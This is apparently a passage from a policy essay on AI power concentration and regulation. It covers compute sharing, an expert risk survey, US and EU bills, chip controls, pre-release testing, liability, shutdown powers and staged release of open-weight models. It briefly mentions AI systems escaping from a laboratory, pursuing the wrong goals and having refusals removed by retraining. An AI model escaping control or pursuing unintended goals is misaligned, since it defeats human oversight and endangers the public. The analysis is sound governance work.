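- Half of this computing runs personal agents, and a billion users share it equally.
- One laboratory controls a tenth of the world total and gives a fifth of its share, the equivalent of 1 million H100s, to its largest internal project.
- Each H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second with a strong model.

Each user then has a fortieth of a chip, which can produce 25 tokens a second around the clock. That is more than twice the speed of the compressed Bonsai model on an iPhone, and enough for a useful agent. The laboratory's project produces a billion tokens a second, so it has as much computing as 40 million users, or about the population of Canada.

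The next table changes the assumptions that matter most.

| Assumptions | One person's daily share of an H100 | People needed to match the project |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 minutes | 40 million |
| Users get 90 per cent of the world's computing | 65 minutes | 22 million |
| Half the computing, shared among 8 billion people | 4.5 minutes | 320 million |
| The project gets 100,000 H100s instead of 1 million | 36 minutes | 4 million |

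A more generous split narrows the gap, but the gap is still in the millions in every row. The billion users in the first row together have 25 times as much computing power as the project, but they could pool it only if the companies that own the chips let them.

### How experts rank the risk

Experts take this danger about as seriously as misuse or loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025.

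For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people, cost over $100 billion or led to lasting authoritarian rule. The table compares the results for power centralisation with those for three other risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | Chance with practical safeguards |
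|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. When the experts could each name three top concerns, 23.5 per cent chose it, second only to the 26.8 per cent who chose weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed that ordinary users of AI were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. One participant said it might persist despite safeguards because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

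The category behind these figures also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of a coup. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 12 to 25 per cent around the 18 per cent estimate. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, and it gives little support for treating concentrated power as a minor issue compared with misuse.

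### Equal access and an equal say

Goertzel's distinction between power among a system's users and power over the system also applies to the computing example. A billion people have equal access, but the companies could halve everyone's 36 minutes at any time and use the rest for their own research.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes five forms of power: economic power, physical force, the authority to make rules, influence over what people know, and influence over the stories a society tells. A personal agent can improve its owner's finances and knowledge, and may help them speak to more people. But it gives them hardly any physical force and no authority over the company that runs it.

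The oil states show why this matters over time. Omanis and Norwegians have both received a good deal from their countries' oil, but Norwegians can vote out the government that manages the money, while Omanis depend on the sultan continuing to provide. A person may have an agent that is generous, capable and free, but if its provider answers to one founder or one government, that person, like the Omanis, depends on whoever is in charge continuing to provide it.

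## What rules can reach in each mode

A law can make an AI provider accountable to someone besides its founder. Regulators can inspect a data centre, fine a company or order it to switch off a model, but they can do much less about a model file stored on hundreds of thousands of home computers. A rule's effect therefore depends on the delivery mode and on where the rule applies, from the sale of chips to the repair of the software that attackers target.

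Most of the measures in the table are still proposals. It shows their status on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission gained power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 | Developers of the largest models must assess risks and report serious incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee | The government could order a large provider to restrict or shut down a model after an incident |
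| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced in July, since revised | Licensed outside auditors would check the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies would test models before internal or public use |

Until Congress acts, American companies are covered by a voluntary accord that their chief executives signed with President Trump in September. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has opposed measures that might hold the industry back. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, and none of the three newest federal proposals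 (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE) would override stronger state rules.

### Chips, data centres and training

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and governments can count these chips and license their export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Under a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.

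These controls can slow the training of a Chinese open-weight model, but they don't affect one that people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg supports the controls, and Platformer notes that they also help Meta's open models compete with Chinese rivals.

Limits on data centres would affect hosted agents most. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Such a halt would make it hard for Meta to expand Muse worldwide but would not affect someone running Muse Glimmer at home.

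Rules on training matter most for autonomous systems inside laboratories, which a rule about public release would not cover. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to oversee the work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

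Dario Amodei proposed a narrower slowdown on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his plan includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

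### Testing before release

A laboratory can test a hosted agent, release it, and fix or withdraw it if something goes wrong. With open weights, the test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous model. That test should also be more demanding and measure what the model can do without its refusals, because owners can remove them by retraining it.

The EU AI Act takes a mixed approach. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, escape some documentation duties. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In the United States, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July set its threshold at 10²⁶. A common estimate of the total is:

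training calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Muse Glimmer, would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold and 560 trillion to cross the American one. Laptop-sized models can therefore fall below both, even if their developers distilled them from much larger ones. Compute thresholds work better for detecting a dangerous ability when it first appears than when it reaches small models a year or two later. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have made this problem worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

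The same text handles open weights more carefully in other ways. It lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its definition of such a risk excludes information the public could already get, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to another company's open model that already gave the same information, which would prevent the danger from growing in small steps.

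The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned, in discussing an earlier plan, that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It also said that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

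In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg proposes giving defenders a head start instead of requiring approval. Laboratories would give the government *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training) and lend it engineers to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. They would still release the model to the public with little or no delay. He argues that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones pull ahead, though he accepts that a longer delay may be safer when the American lead is large.

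This plan would let defenders start before attackers without making the government a gatekeeper. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that emerge late in training, and the plan would give the government no power to stop a release, even if it found a serious danger. Repairs could lag far behind the discovery of flaws, as they did in Project Glasswing. The plan would also give the government the strongest models before anyone else outside the laboratories, which fits poorly with Zuckerberg's aim of favouring individuals.

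### Customers and what they do

Providers of hosted models can check who their customers are and reserve dangerous abilities for people with a good reason to use them. Governments can also restrict access to these models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A website can check people's identities before they download weights, but the check becomes useless once one of them reposts the file.

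Monitoring also depends on where the model runs. A provider can look for suspicious patterns across accounts unless it has promised its users complete privacy. For models inside a laboratory, Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. To monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer, the government would have to watch that person, and few democracies would accept such surveillance of everyone.

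Someone who wants to run hundreds of copies of an open-weight model usually has to rent chips from a cloud company, which knows who is paying and how much computing they use. Requiring cloud companies to identify large customers would cover some of the most dangerous uses of open weights without monitoring anyone's laptop.

### Shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to be able to stop inference, suspend particular users and shut down a model. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order any of these steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's daily revenue last quarter.

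Because people may depend on a model, the bill would require the secretary to consider gentler measures when writing the rules, such as slowing the model or moving essential services to an earlier version. A billion people whose agents pay their bills would need similar measures.

But the bill has large gaps, because it applies only to a provider that:

- offers the model to others through a hosted service or something similar
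- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year
- uses a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

A developer that only posts weights for download would probably not qualify. Muse might not qualify at first either, since it launched in September and most people use it for free. A model that a company keeps for itself would not qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model. The secretary could broaden the definitions each year and would have to consider how companies make weights available.

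### Liability

Liability works best when the developer controls the system and can pay for the damage. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This rule suits a hosted agent that breaks into a hospital's network while doing a harmless task. It would also discourage Meta from leaving responsibility for Muse's actions with users.

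The liability rule fits open weights less well. If someone retrains a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the attack is what that person intended. That person probably can't pay for the damage, and the developer can argue that it no longer controlled the model. Making developers liable for everything strangers do with their weights would end most open releases, but exempting them completely would let them ignore foreseeable harm. Liability for releasing a model without reasonable tests would be a better compromise. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability can't replace testing.

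### Protecting the targets

Some protections work regardless of which model an attacker uses. A patched program resists an attack from a phone, a hosted agent or a system that has escaped from a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is ordering it. Many do this voluntarily. A 2024 American framework tied screening to federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 called for replacing it.

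Screening has to cover every supplier, because a customer turned away by one company can try another. It also needs regular updates, because AI can redesign a harmful protein so that its gene no longer resembles the known version. These measures still have a great advantage over controls on models, because they protect people from open weights already in circulation and from foreign models that domestic law can't reach.

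### A dangerous ability found a month after release

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March, both as a hosted agent and as downloadable weights. By 1 April the agent has 10 million users, and people have downloaded the weights 200,000 times. A researcher then finds that the model can write working attacks on software that controls water pumps.

| Response | Hosted agent | Downloaded weights |
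|---|---|---|
| Block the ability | The provider adds a filter for all users, perhaps within hours | The developer publishes a safer version, which owners may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | The provider moves everyone to an earlier version | Websites delete the file, but existing copies still work |
| Find past misuse | The provider searches its records, if it keeps any | Nobody has complete records |
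| Stop a known attacker | The provider closes the account | Police have to find the person and seize the computer |
| Limit large-scale use | The provider restricts each account | Cloud companies refuse to run the model, but home computers still can |
| Protect the pumps | Their operators install a patch | Their operators install the same patch |

The provider has to act quickly even in the hosted case. If it keeps records for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, it has already deleted its records from 1 March and loses another day's records each day it waits. With a fully private agent, the provider could stop everyone from using the model but could not tell who had already misused it.

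If 99 per cent of the downloaded copies disappeared, 2,000 would remain, and one copy is enough to put the file back online. Shutting down the hosted agent could leave defenders worse off, because law-abiding users would lose it while attackers kept their copies. It might be better to keep the hosted model available to the pumps' operators until they have installed the patch.

Regulators would also struggle to respond. Discovering a dangerous ability is not a "covered incident" under the Kill Switch Act, so the secretary could not order an emergency shutdown until something worse happened. The SAFE AI Act would include emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to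 withdraw or recall a model, but the developer could not retrieve 200,000 copies even if ordered to.

### Licences and releases that nobody can undo

Licensing has its own dangers. Large companies can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay more easily than new competitors can. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says the audits in an earlier federal bill could expose developers' trade secrets. A government that must approve every model could also punish its critics or demand special access, which would increase the risk of the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

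Carefully designed rules can reduce these problems. FRONTIER's July text requires annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million, so most start-ups would be exempt. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to a court would make it harder for officials to favour particular companies.

Licensing can even be used against concentration. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The plan would also require each AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a licence from Congress and renew it every ten years. This would weaken the largest companies, but by giving politicians great power over them.

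The objection to open release is that nobody can withdraw dangerous weights once a developer has released them. A regulator who wrongly delays a safe model can still approve it later, although people lose its benefits in the meantime. Supporters of open weights can reply that this permanence also protects users, because a future government can't take the model away from its opponents. That is a strong argument for releasing models whose abilities people already understand, but a much weaker one for releasing a new frontier model that outsiders have had no time to examine.

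### Releasing in stages

Staged access is a middle course in which a developer gives a new model first to safety testers and then to people who defend important systems, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The developer then offers the model to the public as a hosted service and releases the weights only after a further wait. Each stage before the weights are released lets more people look for faults while the developer can still withdraw the model.

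The length of the last wait before the weights come out matters. Suppose outsiders take an average of three months to find a dangerous ability in a hosted model and are equally likely to find it at any time. They would find it before release 28 per cent of the time with a one-month wait, 63 per cent with three months and 86 per cent with six. In the water-pump example, even a two-month wait would have kept the dangerous weights off people's computers.

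Competitors limit what waiting can achieve. If another developer released equally capable weights after four months, only those four months of waiting would count, and the 86 per cent would fall to 74 per cent. Staging therefore works better if the main developers, including those in China, agree on it.

Delayed access also harms the people who have to wait. A small security firm outside the first group has weaker tools than its competitors inside it, and volunteers who maintain important software may be among the last to get help. Researchers in poorer countries may wait longest, especially if they rely on open weights because they can't afford a hosted service. Patients lose time too if only a few approved laboratories can use a biology model that could help find a treatment.

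Developers could reduce these drawbacks by letting an independent body choose the early users and by reserving places for volunteers and foreign researchers. Each stage should also have an end date, and the developer or regulator should have to publish its reasons for any extension. Without an end date, a temporary precaution could leave the strongest AI with a small group permanently.
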